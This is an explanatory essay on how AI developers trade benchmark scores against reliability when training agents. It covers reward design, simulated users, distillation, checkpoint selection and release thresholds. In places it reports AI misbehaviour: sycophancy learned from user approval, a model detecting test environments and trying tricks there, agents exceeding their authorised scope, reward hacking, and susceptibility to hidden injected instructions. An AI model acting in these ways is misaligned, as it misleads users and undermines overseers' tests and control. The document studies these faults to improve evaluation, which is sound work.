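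User habits can bias a test in the opposite direction. MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how the company tested models for its role-play products, in which people hold long conversations with fictional characters. Until mid-2024, MiniMax judged new models by A/B tests of how long users stayed and how many messages they exchanged. The tests could take a week or more. Long-term users often rejected even a model MiniMax considered better, because a familiar character suddenly sounded different.

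MiniMax responded by limiting its tests to characters that users had not met before. This removes the effect of habit, but it also leaves out the people who have used the product most. Habit probably affects tests of work agents too. A programmer who has learned to phrase requests for the old model may get worse results from the new one at first, so a short test would underrate the new model.

### How MiniMax filters role-play feedback

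Unit tests can't grade a role-play answer, so MiniMax relies heavily on preferences, but it found the raw signals very noisy. For example, users press "regenerate" most often at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, because they want that moment to be perfect. A reward that counted every retry as a failure would penalise the model for writing the scenes users care about most.

When MiniMax trained directly on raw feedback, models tended to copy extreme, clickbait-like responses or drift towards a bland average. The company now processes the signals in several steps before it trains on them:

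1. It groups the people giving feedback by activity level, style of interaction and time of day, so that one group's habits don't dominate.
2. It analyses which signals actually predict satisfaction, adjusting for other influences and removing outliers.
3. It discards examples that fail basic quality checks, even if the user enjoyed them. Broken but funny text is one example.
4. During training, it monitors the variety of the model's responses and stops when variety drops sharply.

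The last step is necessary because the model often begins to overfit by its second pass through the data. The quality checks are easier to transfer to other kinds of agents. MiniMax observes that people disagree about which reply is best but can usually agree that a reply breaks character or contradicts the story. Similarly, the developer of a coding agent could use ratings to choose between working patches and ignore praise for patches that fail their tests.

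MiniMax found that session length predicted satisfaction well and the number of turns predicted it less well, but this finding doesn't transfer so easily to coding agents, where a long session may mean that the user is struggling. Even in role-play, people may stay longer because a character has become hard to leave, which is close to the emotional over-reliance that concerned OpenAI. MiniMax doesn't publish a comparison of models trained with and without the filtering, so it is hard to say how much each step helps.

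MiniMax's two accounts also describe the source of the feedback differently. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* refers to real product interactions, while the role-play account describes a large annotation team that uses the product as "proxy users". Both may be accurate if the product interactions are the team's conversations. But paid annotators may behave differently from customers. For example, how long they spend in a session could depend on a work schedule as well as on enjoyment.

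### Limits set by privacy and consent

A thumbs-down is useless for training without the conversation it refers to. Developers who train models on product data therefore need to process what users wrote, which for a coding agent can include a company's private code. A model may also memorise some of the text it trains on. Converting an interaction into a numerical reward doesn't remove these risks, because the training update still depends on the text that received the reward.

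Asking users for permission to train on their sessions protects them, but it skews the data toward those who agree. Suppose hobbyists and companies use an agent equally, and 80% of hobbyists but only 20% of companies agree. Companies would then account for half of the use but only a fifth of the training data. The agent would learn mostly from small personal projects, even though its mistakes might do more harm in company systems. Developers could give the company sessions more weight, but the companies that agree may differ from those that refuse.

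Consent also matters when a developer releases a new version to find out how it behaves. OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase would let users choose to test some models and give feedback before launch. Volunteers know they are testing something unfinished, which is fairer to them than an unannounced change. They are probably more curious and more tolerant of faults than the average user, so good results with them are weaker evidence of how the model will do with everyone else.

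Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. If each organisation's data trained only its own version, the agent could adapt to that organisation's code without exposing it to others. But Jackson and colleagues present the idea as a way to improve performance, and don't describe keeping each organisation's data separate. A small organisation might also produce too little feedback, since their method needs large batches of data to make visible progress.

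### Simulated users

Simulated users can take part in thousands of conversations without anyone's private files, and failed experiments don't annoy real users. They can also add the back-and-forth missing from ordinary coding tasks, which usually give the agent one complete request and then grade the result. For its M3 model, MiniMax built a simulator that imitates how developers work with an agent over a longer session. It adds detail to a request, discusses possible solutions, corrects the agent's work and switches to other tasks. MiniMax uses it in both training and evaluation.

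A simulated user might ask for a new page on a website. After seeing a draft, the user asks for a different layout, then interrupts to have a bug fixed before returning to the page. An agent that forgets the new layout fails, even if its first draft was excellent.

The choice of reward matters as much as the simulated conversation. If the simulated user rates its own satisfaction, the agent may learn to please the simulator, as GPT-4o learned to please people. A safer design has the simulator make the requests and uses tests or other checks to grade the finished work against the latest one. MiniMax doesn't say which kind of reward it uses.

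Simulated users can also teach an agent the wrong habits if they are more patient than real users. Suppose an agent completes a vague request correctly 60% of the time, or 90% of the time if it first asks a question and gets an answer. If simulated users always answer, the agent would learn to ask. But if 40% of real users abandon the session when asked, asking lowers the success rate to 54%. In this example, asking helps only if fewer than one in three users leave.

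Developers can check a simulator's fidelity by comparing its behaviour with that of real users, including how often they answer questions, change their minds or give up. They also need to check whether agents rank in the same order with simulated and real users. Neither check shows whether gains from training with the simulator carry over to real users. To test that, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the simulator and one without, and compare how well they perform for real users.

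MiniMax reports none of these results for M3. The scores it published with the model come from benchmarks of coding, office work and other skills, and they don't isolate the simulator's effect. Using the same simulator for training and evaluation is also a problem, because an agent that has adapted to the simulator's peculiarities will score well. A separate simulator would help, but two simulators built from similar models may share the same faults.

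MiniMax's role-play work provides a limited check on simulated users. The company tested models in 100-turn conversations in which each model played both the character and the user. The results were statistically similar when one fixed model played the user instead. This suggests that the choice of simulator didn't affect that evaluation much, but it doesn't show that either simulator behaved like a person. MiniMax says the benchmark's scores correlate closely with performance in the live product, which would be better evidence, but it gives no figure for the correlation.

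Jackson and colleagues at Cursor are more sceptical. They argue that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer, and that a model of the user always introduces some error. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says the model sometimes recognises an artificial environment and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production. This is an anecdote from a company with an interest in training on live use, but it suggests that a more realistic simulated user would not be enough, because the files, tools and timing also have to be convincing.

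The same uncertainty affects some reliability measurements. A high score on τ-bench, for example, shows that an agent deals consistently with a model playing a customer. Real customers may leave out their booking number, lose their temper or ask for two things at once. A developer could look for such behaviour in real conversations and add it to the simulator, but that again requires access to customers' data.

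## Combining both objectives in one training pipeline

A developer may have test results, rule violations, confidence reports and user feedback, and must use them all to train one model. Developers can combine these signals in the reward or in the mix of training tasks, or they can train several specialised models and merge what those models have learned. They also have to weigh the signals against each other when they choose which checkpoint to release.

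### Two checkpoints and the price of a violation

Suppose a developer tests two checkpoints of a customer-service agent. Checkpoint A completes 80% of the tasks and breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, in 4%. Checkpoint B completes 76% and breaks a rule in 1%. A weighted sum subtracts $\lambda$ points of score for each percentage point of violations:

$$S_A=80-4\lambda,\qquad S_B=76-\lambda.$$

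B has the higher total when $3\lambda>4$, or when a point of violations counts for more than 1.33 points of score. The right $\lambda$ depends on what a violation costs the people who use the agent, so it can't be determined from the test results. Suppose each completed task saves a shop \$6. If staff can undo a violation for \$5, 100 tasks are worth \$460 with A and \$451 with B, so the shop should choose A. If each violation costs \$50, 100 tasks are worth \$280 with A and \$406 with B. The two checkpoints are worth the same to the shop when a violation costs \$8. A developer who uses one $\lambda$ for all customers is therefore guessing their average cost.

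A constraint instead sets a limit on violations. If the limit is 2%, the developer rejects A and selects B, however many more tasks A completes. The limit also reflects a judgement about how harmful violations are, but a cruder one, since a rate of 1.9% counts as no worse than zero and 2.1% counts as unacceptable.

The two methods can also select different models when neither seems extreme. Consider a checkpoint C that completes 77% of tasks with violations in 2%. C wins under the ceiling because it just qualifies and completes more tasks than B. No weight would select C, because it beats B only if $\lambda$ is below 1 and beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5.

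Ceilings are also sensitive to measurement error. In a test of 100 tasks, A would pass 23% of the time by committing two or fewer violations, while B would fail 8% of the time by committing three or more. With 1,000 tasks, A would pass less than 0.1% of the time.

A pass/fail gate gives no reward to an attempt that breaks a rule. It can be more lenient than a weighted sum because an attempt can lose only its reward for success. If all the violations occurred in attempts that otherwise succeeded, the gate would lower A's score to 76% and B's to 75%, and A would still win. If they all occurred in failed attempts, the gate would change nothing. The gate therefore never lowers the score by more than one point per point of violations, which is below the 1.33 needed to favour B. Gates work better for faults that make the rest of the work worthless, such as an application that doesn't start. However,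 if almost every early attempt fails the gate, the model has nothing to learn from.

During training, a developer can enforce a ceiling on violations by raising $\lambda$ while the violation rate is above the ceiling and lowering $\lambda$ when it is below. The developer then doesn't have to choose a fixed weight, but the violation rate tends to settle near the ceiling. With a 2% ceiling, the penalty weakens once the rate falls below 2%, so training does little to reduce violations further.

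### The alignment tax

OpenAI faced an early version of this problem when it trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the model on demonstrations by about 40 contractors, trained a second model to predict which answers contractors would prefer, and used its predictions as a reinforcement-learning reward. In 85% of comparisons, the contractors preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3. InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should use only information in the prompt.

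Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning lowered performance on several public benchmarks, including SQuAD and DROP (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (sentence completion), and a set of French-to-English translations. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that a large loss would encourage people to use models that were more capable but less likely to do what users wanted.

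Their remedy was a weighted sum that included some of the original pre-training:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the predicted preference for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the fine-tuned model before reinforcement learning. The $\beta$ term penalises the model for drifting from $\pi_0$. The $\gamma$ term rewards it for still predicting passages $z$ from the pre-training text.

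Adding the pre-training term reduced the performance drops on all the affected benchmarks without much change in the contractors' preferences. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing $\beta$ worked less well, since it substantially reduced the preference reward and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. One likely reason is that the $\beta$ term only compares the models on answers to customers' prompts, while the pre-training text exercises many other skills.

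How much a drop in benchmark scores matters also depends on what users ask for. Classification and question answering, which public benchmarks mostly test, made up about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of public benchmark tasks. For many customers, losing a few points on DROP would have mattered little.

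Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They say the evaluation priorities reflected what they really cared about, and that training for those priorities would have required difficult design decisions, which they left to later work.

### MiniMax's reward for process, speed and performance

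MiniMax's M2 agents use a weighted sum of a different kind. An attempt may run to 192,000 tokens and thousands of actions, so a single pass or fail at the end gives little indication of which actions helped. According to *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, the reward at each step $t$ is

$$r_t=\alpha\,r_t^{\text{process}}+\beta\,r_t^{\text{speed}}+r_t^{\text{perf}}.$$

The process reward penalises badly formatted tool calls and mixing languages, and rewards well-structured reasoning. The performance reward depends on the task. The speed reward, $h(T/T_{\text{baseline}})$, compares the attempt's elapsed time, including waiting for tools, with a reference time, and $h$ falls as the attempt gets slower. Raschka, in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*, points out that two attempts can use similar numbers of tokens but feel very different to a user if one makes every tool call in sequence and the other makes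 several at once.

In its announcement of M2.5, MiniMax presents the time reward as a way to match training to user experience. M2.5 averaged 22.8 minutes per SWE-bench Verified task, down from 31.3 for M2.1, while its score rose to 80.2%. It used only 5% fewer tokens, so most of the time saved must have come from other changes. MiniMax credits several factors, including parallel tool calls and the speed at which it serves the model, but serving speed is unrelated to the reward.

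A speed reward can reduce reliability if checking takes time. Suppose running the full test suite before finishing raises the chance of a correct patch from 85% to 95% but lowers the agent's speed reward by 0.2. The expected performance reward rises by only 0.1, so training teaches the agent to skip the tests. As printed, MiniMax's formula also adds the speed reward whether or not the attempt succeeds, which would give a quick failure a higher reward than a slow one. The company may handle both problems through its choice of $\beta$ and $h$, but it doesn't publish either.

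The report's main text also does not compare M2 with a version trained without the speed or process reward. MiniMax did publish controlled comparisons, known as ablations, for parts of the model's architecture. One held the model's size and training data fixed and divided its internal "experts" into smaller units. The rewards may well work as described, but readers have much less evidence for them than for the architecture.

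DeepSeek lets users choose their own trade-off between speed and quality. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes three modes that differ in how long the model thinks, each trained with a different length penalty and context limit. The Pro model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rises from 59.1 in the quickest mode to 63.3 in the middle one and 67.9 in the slowest. On MCP-Atlas, the middle mode scores 74.2 and the slowest 73.6, so the extra thinking time doesn't seem to help there. Much as with a confidence target for abstention, the user sets the trade-off instead of the developer, but the user has to know which setting the task needs.

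### Training on everything at once, or in stages

A composite reward combines signals within one attempt. Developers also have to combine different kinds of tasks, since most users want one model that can write code, search the web and hold a conversation. Improving one skill often harms another, which Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls a "see-saw" effect. *UI-MOPD* (2026) gives the example that reinforcement learning on mathematics may shorten a model's reasoning and make its open-ended writing worse.

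MiniMax trains M2 on reasoning, coding, agent and general conversation tasks at the same time. According to MiniMax, training only on agent tasks risks making the model lose its general knowledge and reasoning, and training on one domain after another causes "negative transfer", in which gains in a new domain erode those from earlier ones. Every stage of M2's training includes all four domains, but reasoning and general tasks dominate at first. In later stages, the shares of coding and agent tasks grow, and the tasks become harder and longer.

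MiniMax claims that this improves basic reasoning, performance in each domain and users' experience together, but again its main text has no comparison with sequential training. Its published scores suggest that the balance isn't perfect. From M2.5 to M2.7, 22 of the 23 benchmarks in its main results improved, including an internal test of financial modelling, which rose from 33.8 to 57.0, but MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 85.2 to 81.8. A later chart in the report shows eleven benchmarks that all improved across three releases, but it omits MMLU-Pro. Only an ablation could show whether the drop came from the growing share of agent and coding tasks or from some other difference between the models or their tests.

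Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, supply the kind of comparison that MiniMax's report lacks, though on a smaller model. They started from one fine-tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and used reinforcement learning to train a separate specialist in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. They then tried six ways to get all three skills into one model. The table shows what share of each specialist's gain over the starting model each method kept:

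| Method | Mathematics | Instructions | Software | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Successive stages | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' recorded attempts | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Distilling the specialists on the new model's own attempts | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

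Training covered instruction following first, then mathematics, then software. Mathematics scores fell during the software stage, so some earlier gains did erode, as MiniMax warned. But instruction following kept 98% of its gain through both later stages. Interference seems to depend on which skills follow each other, and Ma and colleagues' main comparison used only one order.

The mathematics column is also less precise than it looks, because the specialist beat the starting model by only 9.3 points on two AIME competitions with 60 problems in total. The difference between 57% and 89% of that gain is about two problems. The training curve is better evidence that later stages can do damage, because it shows the same model getting worse.

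Mixed training avoids the worst losses but falls short of the specialist in every domain. The developer also has to choose the proportions of the mix, which weight users' needs much as $\lambda$ does. If 10% of training tasks involve vague requests but 40% of customers' requests are vague, the developer has implicitly undervalued the skill of handling them.

### Merging and distilling specialists

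Training specialist models separately lets each team use the reward that suits its domain, and one team's failed run doesn't disrupt the others. The difficult part is combining the models into one afterwards.

Merging the weights of specialist models requires almost no further training. The simplest method is to average the weights. With three specialists, averaging shrinks the changes each one learned to a third of their size, which may be why it kept only about a third of the gains in Ma and colleagues' experiment. Adding the changes together, called task arithmetic, worked far better but kept only 72% of the gain in mathematics. Ma and colleagues conclude that merging is unreliable because the outcome depends on the benchmark and on the coefficients used to scale each specialist's changes.

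Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the specialists, which act as teachers. Imitating recorded attempts has a known weakness. The student only sees situations that its teachers got into, so it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation has the student make its own attempt, and then the teacher for that domain calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token the student wrote. In the simplest version, each token $y_t$ gets the value

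$$\hat A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}.$$

If the student chose a token with probability 0.3 and the teacher assigns it a probability of 0.6, the value is 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher assigns it 0.1, the value is −1.10 and training makes it less likely. The student therefore gets feedback on every token of a long attempt instead of a single score at the end.

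Ma and colleagues propose this method themselves, so its first place in the table should be read with some caution. They also report using it for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. The student matched or beat its teachers on five of seven benchmarks but scored 2.2 points lower on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and 0.8 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Distillation had narrowed the IFBench gap from 13.5 points, but a developer who looked only at mathematics and coding contests would have missed the gap that remained.

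Other experiments show distillation failing in less favourable conditions:

- In *P$^2$-MOPD* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student began as a merger of its teachers and already had 44% of the medical teacher's gain. After ordinary distillation it had less than that in all three runs, although a modified method recovered most of the teachers' gains.
- *Open-MOPD* (2026) traces uneven results to three causes: some domains produce more tokens, some produce larger rewards, and rewards go out of date when the system reuses them for several updates. Correcting all three reduced the average gap between student and specialists from 3.50 points to 0.31.

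A coding attempt may be a hundred times longer than a reply to a short question, so if every token counts equally, the student mostly learns to code. Giving each domain equal total weight fixes that imbalance, but it is still a choice about how much each domain should matter.

DeepSeek adopted distillation on a large scale. For DeepSeek-V4, it replaced its earlier stage of mixed reinforcement learning with distillation from more than ten specialists. Its objective is another weighted sum:

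$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_i w_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is a specialist and $w_i$ its weight. DeepSeek typically sets the weights by the "relative importance" of each specialist and doesn't say how it decides what is important. To make training more stable, it compares the models' probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student chose. *DeepSeek-V4* asserts that distillation largely avoids the losses from merging weights and from mixed reinforcement learning, but its post-training section includes no side-by-side test.

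Some developers keep successive training stages and use distillation to restore skills weakened along the way. *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation* (2026) lists GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models that use distillation between stages to integrate or recover skills that have declined. *UI-MOPD* describes GLM-5 somewhat differently, as using distillation for its final step. In either case, an earlier checkpoint can be used as a teacher to restore skills lost in later training, if the developer has noticed the loss.

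None of these experiments directly tests whether a pipeline can combine benchmark performance with reliability. Ma and colleagues combined mathematics, instruction following and software repair, and measured all three by average scores. Instruction following is the closest of the three to what users mean by dependability, but consistency, calibrated confidence and restraint matter in every domain. When a user asks an agent to fix a bug without touching the database, a system that assigns one teacher per task would probably send the attempt to the software specialist. If that specialist was trained only on test results, its training may never have rewarded following such an instruction, and distillation would pass the same behavior on to the student.

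### Choosing the checkpoint to release

A developer can correct some of the imbalance at the end of training by choosing a different checkpoint, so the evidence behind that choice matters as much as the reward. Public benchmarks are easy to run and allow comparison with rivals, but a model can score well on them despite a serious weakness. While developing its earlier model MiniMax-Text-01, MiniMax tried a mechanism that needed less compute to handle long inputs. It seemed to match the standard mechanism on public benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at complex multi-step reasoning. MiniMax then developed its own proxy measures for these weaknesses, but says that their correlation with real performance is "fragile".

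A model's loss on held-out demonstrations can be a poor guide to how much people will like its answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that this loss rose after one pass through the fine-tuning data, but further passes improved both the model's predicted preference score and people's actual ratings. They trained for 16 passes and chose the final fine-tuned model by its predicted preference score.

A model is less likely to have seen private tasks in training, and developers can base them on their own users' work. DeepSeek collected about 200 difficult coding tasks from more than 50 of its engineers, each with the original code, a working environment and a scoring rubric, and kept 30 after checking their quality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 67% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 47%, Claude Opus 4.5 70% and the best model in the comparison 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed only one task fewer than Claude Opus 4.5,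 and the standard error is about 9 points, so the test can detect large differences between checkpoints but not small ones. It is also far too small to measure rare harm, since a checkpoint that breaks a rule in 4% of tasks would have a 29% chance of showing no violations in 30 tasks.

To test its model on office work, DeepSeek had people compare the model's results with those of Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese professional tasks, without knowing which model produced which. DeepSeek's model won or tied 63% of the time. Separate scores showed that it completed the core task well but sometimes ignored formatting instructions, where it slightly trailed Claude. The win rate alone would have hidden that difference. A law firm that must file documents in a fixed format might still prefer Claude.

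A private test set is no longer an independent test once the developer also trains on it. MiniMax has turned most of the tasks its staff perform into training environments. This should bring training closer to real work, but MiniMax can no longer use those tasks to test how M2.5 handles work it hasn't seen. The company did test M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified in two less familiar scaffolds, where it scored 79.7% (Droid) and 76.1% (OpenCode), compared with 80.2% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored lower in OpenCode than in Droid, so the drop may be due more to OpenCode than to M2.5. A developer could run the same check on each candidate checkpoint and reject those whose scores fall too far.

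Repeatedly selecting changes by their scores on a private test set makes those scores less reliable, even if no task enters the training data. MiniMax had M2.7 improve an internal coding scaffold over 100 rounds, in which the model analysed failures, changed the scaffold's code and tested the result. Performance on the company's own evaluations rose by 30%. Raschka notes that MiniMax gives too little detail for others to reproduce the figure. After 100 rounds, some of the gain could be due to luck or adaptation to those particular tests.

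Developers can test checkpoints under conditions closer to actual use by replaying product tasks. They save the starting point of each real request and run every new checkpoint from there. OpenAI did a simple version of this for InstructGPT, testing it on prompts from customers whose data it had not used in training. Replay works well when the model gives one answer, but with an agent, the user's second message was a response to what the old version did. If the new checkpoint asks a question or edits a different file, the recorded reply no longer makes sense, and the developer needs a simulated user or a person to continue. Replay also requires files and services to be as they were at the time of the request, which is probably one reason to prefer tasks from a company's own engineers.

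Staff use avoids this problem because people respond to what the new model does. DeepSeek surveyed 85 of its developers and researchers who used DeepSeek-V4-Pro for coding in their daily work. When asked whether it was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes, 39% leaned towards yes and fewer than 9% said no. Respondents also complained that it made trivial mistakes, misread vague prompts and sometimes overthought. These complaints are more useful for choosing a checkpoint than the approval figure because they describe problems that a pass rate wouldn't show, such as an agent spending ten minutes on a one-minute job.

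MiniMax reports that M2.5 completes 30% of the company's tasks on its own and writes 80% of the company's new code. Those figures measure how much staff use the model, not how often they correct it. Like volunteers who try a model before launch, employees may be more forgiving than the average customer, and they are probably better at working around the model's faults. A customer new to the model will probably write vaguer prompts and take longer to notice when the agent has misread one.

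## Which objective should decide when they conflict

Tests can show a developer what each checkpoint gains and loses, but someone still has to decide which loss to accept. The developer could put benchmark scores first, let users decide, or set a minimum level of reliability and pursue capability as long as the model meets it. It could also expect better models to make the choice unnecessary.

### Two agents and a costly mistake

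A company wants an agent to process its invoices. Each invoice processed correctly is worth 1 unit to the company. A failure that nobody notices, such as a payment to the wrong supplier, costs 30. A bold agent succeeds on 95% of invoices and fails unnoticed on 5%. A cautious agent succeeds on 88%, hands 10% back at no cost, and fails unnoticed on 2%. Their expected values per invoice are

$$V_{\text{bold}}=0.95-0.05\times 30=-0.55,\qquad V_{\text{cautious}}=0.88-0.02\times 30=0.28.$$

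The bold agent has the higher success rate, but the company would be better off using no agent than using it. The bold agent would be the better choice if an unnoticed failure cost less than 2.33, because its 7 extra successes per 100 invoices would outweigh its 3 extra failures. At costs between 19 and 44, only the cautious agent is worth using, and above 44 neither is.

Now suppose an employee checks each processed invoice before payment. Each check costs 0.1, and a failure caught in time costs nothing more. The employee doesn't check the invoices that the cautious agent hands back.

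| Share of failures the employee catches | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| No review | −0.55 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.84 | 0.78 |

Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's work before it takes effect, as programmers do with a coding assistant, from automation, where the agent's output is the final action. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

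Human review must be much more accurate to make a less reliable agent the better choice than to make it worth using. In the example, both agents are worth using even if the employee misses one failure in five, but the bold agent is the better choice only if the employee catches more than about 93% of failures. That is hard for someone who sees 19 correct invoices for every wrong one. Careful checking also takes longer, and at a catch rate of 95%, the bold agent stays ahead only if each check costs less than 0.25.

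### Benchmark scores first

MiniMax makes a good case for benchmarks, although it doesn't put them first. Its example is BrowseComp, a test of web search. Users will rarely ask for a paper in which some author's name has a particular third letter, but MiniMax argues that a model that can find one has strong basic search skills.

Benchmarks also allow comparisons that user data don't. Two companies can run the same tasks, whereas their products' approval rates reflect different customers doing different work. A developer can rerun a benchmark after every change to the model. A company whose score falls on a fixed test can't easily redefine success, whereas it can choose its own definition of "reliable".

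Some evidence suggests that fixed tests rank models usefully even when their absolute scores mislead. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about what a test is looking for. These models respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases, so the tests underestimated the production rate. But models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production. A ranking may therefore be enough to choose between two checkpoints, but it can't show whether either is good enough to release. Small differences in absolute rates can matter to that decision. If the cautious agent's unnoticed failures rose from 2% to 3% at the same success rate, it would no longer be worth using.

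A benchmark of average success would select the bold agent, but a defender of benchmarks could change the scoring to subtract 30 points for each unnoticed failure. Rabanser and colleagues also recommend tests that generate new variants, with renamed fields, reordered responses and adjustable fault rates, and ask developers to report reliability alongside accuracy. Such changes would remove much of the disagreement, but a leaderboard would still have to apply one penalty for all customers, even though failures harm some more than others.

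Replaying real requests lets developers compare agents on the same tasks, as a benchmark does, but with tasks that came from users. OpenAI has a separate model simulate the tool responses, based on a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls, so that a new agent can take a different path from the old one. The company warns that if the simulated responses are inconsistent, the agent can realize that the setting is artificial.

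### The last word for users

In October 2025, MiniMax asked whether developers should align an agent with benchmarks or with users, and answered "both". Benchmarks build skill, but MiniMax wrote that the agent must ultimately be aligned with the user, by which it meant that those skills must work everywhere.

The best argument for this order is that a benchmark score has no value of its own. Developers want high scores because they expect higher-scoring agents to work better for users. If good evidence shows that raising the score made an agent worse for users, the higher score is no reason to prefer that agent.

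Good evidence is hard to get. Users' reactions are also a proxy, and the GPT-4o update showed that users can like a change that makes a model's advice less trustworthy. MiniMax avoids part of this problem because it treats the user as someone with unfamiliar tools and software for whom the agent must work, rather than someone whose approval it must win. But its answer describes the purpose of training, not how many benchmark points a developer should give up for a more reliable agent.

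Users also want different things. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a creative-writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be very bad at its job, while a company that automates its invoices wants that repetition. Deferring to users works best when each can choose for themselves, for example by setting a confidence threshold. It helps less with a property such as honest reporting, which the developer has to build into the model for everyone.

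### A minimum before release

Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a sandboxed trial to real work, much as aircraft systems need certification before they enter service. The levels would depend on the job. Their 2026 submission to a US government standards centre, Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, says that a chatbot handling financial transactions needs higher scores than an internal research assistant. A code-writing agent might face stricter limits on destructive operations.

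The proposal covers only the minimum. A developer or deployer could add a rule to use benchmark scores to choose the most capable agent among those that meet it.

Unlike a fixed weight, this approach doesn't let a large gain in capability buy an unacceptable failure rate. The minimum also need not be arbitrary. An agent that succeeds with probability $s$ and fails unnoticed with probability $f$, at a cost of $L$ per failure, is worth using without review only if

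$$s-fL>0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad f<\frac{s}{L}.$$

If an agent succeeds on 90% of tasks, the limit on unnoticed failures is 3% when each failure does 30 times as much harm as a success does good, and 0.3% when it does 300 times as much. Safety-critical industries already set stricter limits where failures do more harm. Rabanser and colleagues cite the strictest level of one industrial standard, which requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000, and the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

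Proving that an agent meets such a limit takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that its rate of unnoticed failures is below 3%, a tester needs about 100 tasks in a row without one. A limit of 0.3% takes about 1,000 tasks, and a limit of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000. Someone also has to inspect every result closely enough to find failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Most of this work has to be repeated, because the submission recommends rerunning the evaluation at regular intervals to catch changes in reliability that a model update can cause and that accuracy doesn't reveal.

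Rabanser and colleagues raise further objections to their proposal. Developers could raise reliability scores without fixing the underlying faults. A company could also treat a passing score as sufficient and deploy too early, although an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing something its user never wanted. The researchers therefore want human oversight, incident monitoring and sandboxed tests to continue alongside the thresholds. These objections are good reasons not to rely on a threshold alone, but they apply at least as strongly to a release decision based on accuracy.

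### Waiting for better models

There is a good case for expecting the conflict to fade as agents become more capable. An agent that never hands work back and fails unnoticed on a share $f$ of invoices has an expected value of $1-31f$. At 99% accuracy, that is 0.69, compared with 0.28 for the cautious agent. Any accuracy above 97.7% beats the cautious agent, so a sufficiently capable agent has little need for caution, at least on this job.

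OpenAI has reported a large improvement of this kind between two generations of models. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when tested without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The test targets a fault OpenAI already knew about, so the result is better evidence of a successful repair than of general restraint. The true failure rate may also be above zero. No failures in 60 cases, for example, would be compatible with a rate of 5%.

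People may also give better models riskier work. If the company trusts its 99% agent with payments where an unnoticed failure costs 300, the expected value falls to −2.01 per payment. Researchers at Princeton University argue that the reliability gap widens in practice because people entrust more capable agents with more consequential actions. If so, the conflict may fade for each job but return when agents are given a more ambitious one.

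Different aspects of reliability also don't always improve together. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from the security company Gray Swan, which measured reward hacking across recent models. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the seven best places. Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of the worst reward-hacking rates, but its Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it read, with a 2.3% rate of successful attacks. These are different models, and Flash may simply be less capable. Still, a customer could choose badly by assuming that a developer that does well on one measure will do well on the other.

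Rabanser and colleagues suggest another way the conflict could shrink, though they call it speculative. An agent could explore different strategies while its developer prepares it for a job, then follow one consistent plan once deployed. This would offer some of the benefits of both a flexible agent and a fixed program, but it would require deliberate design, not capability alone.

### Who bears the cost

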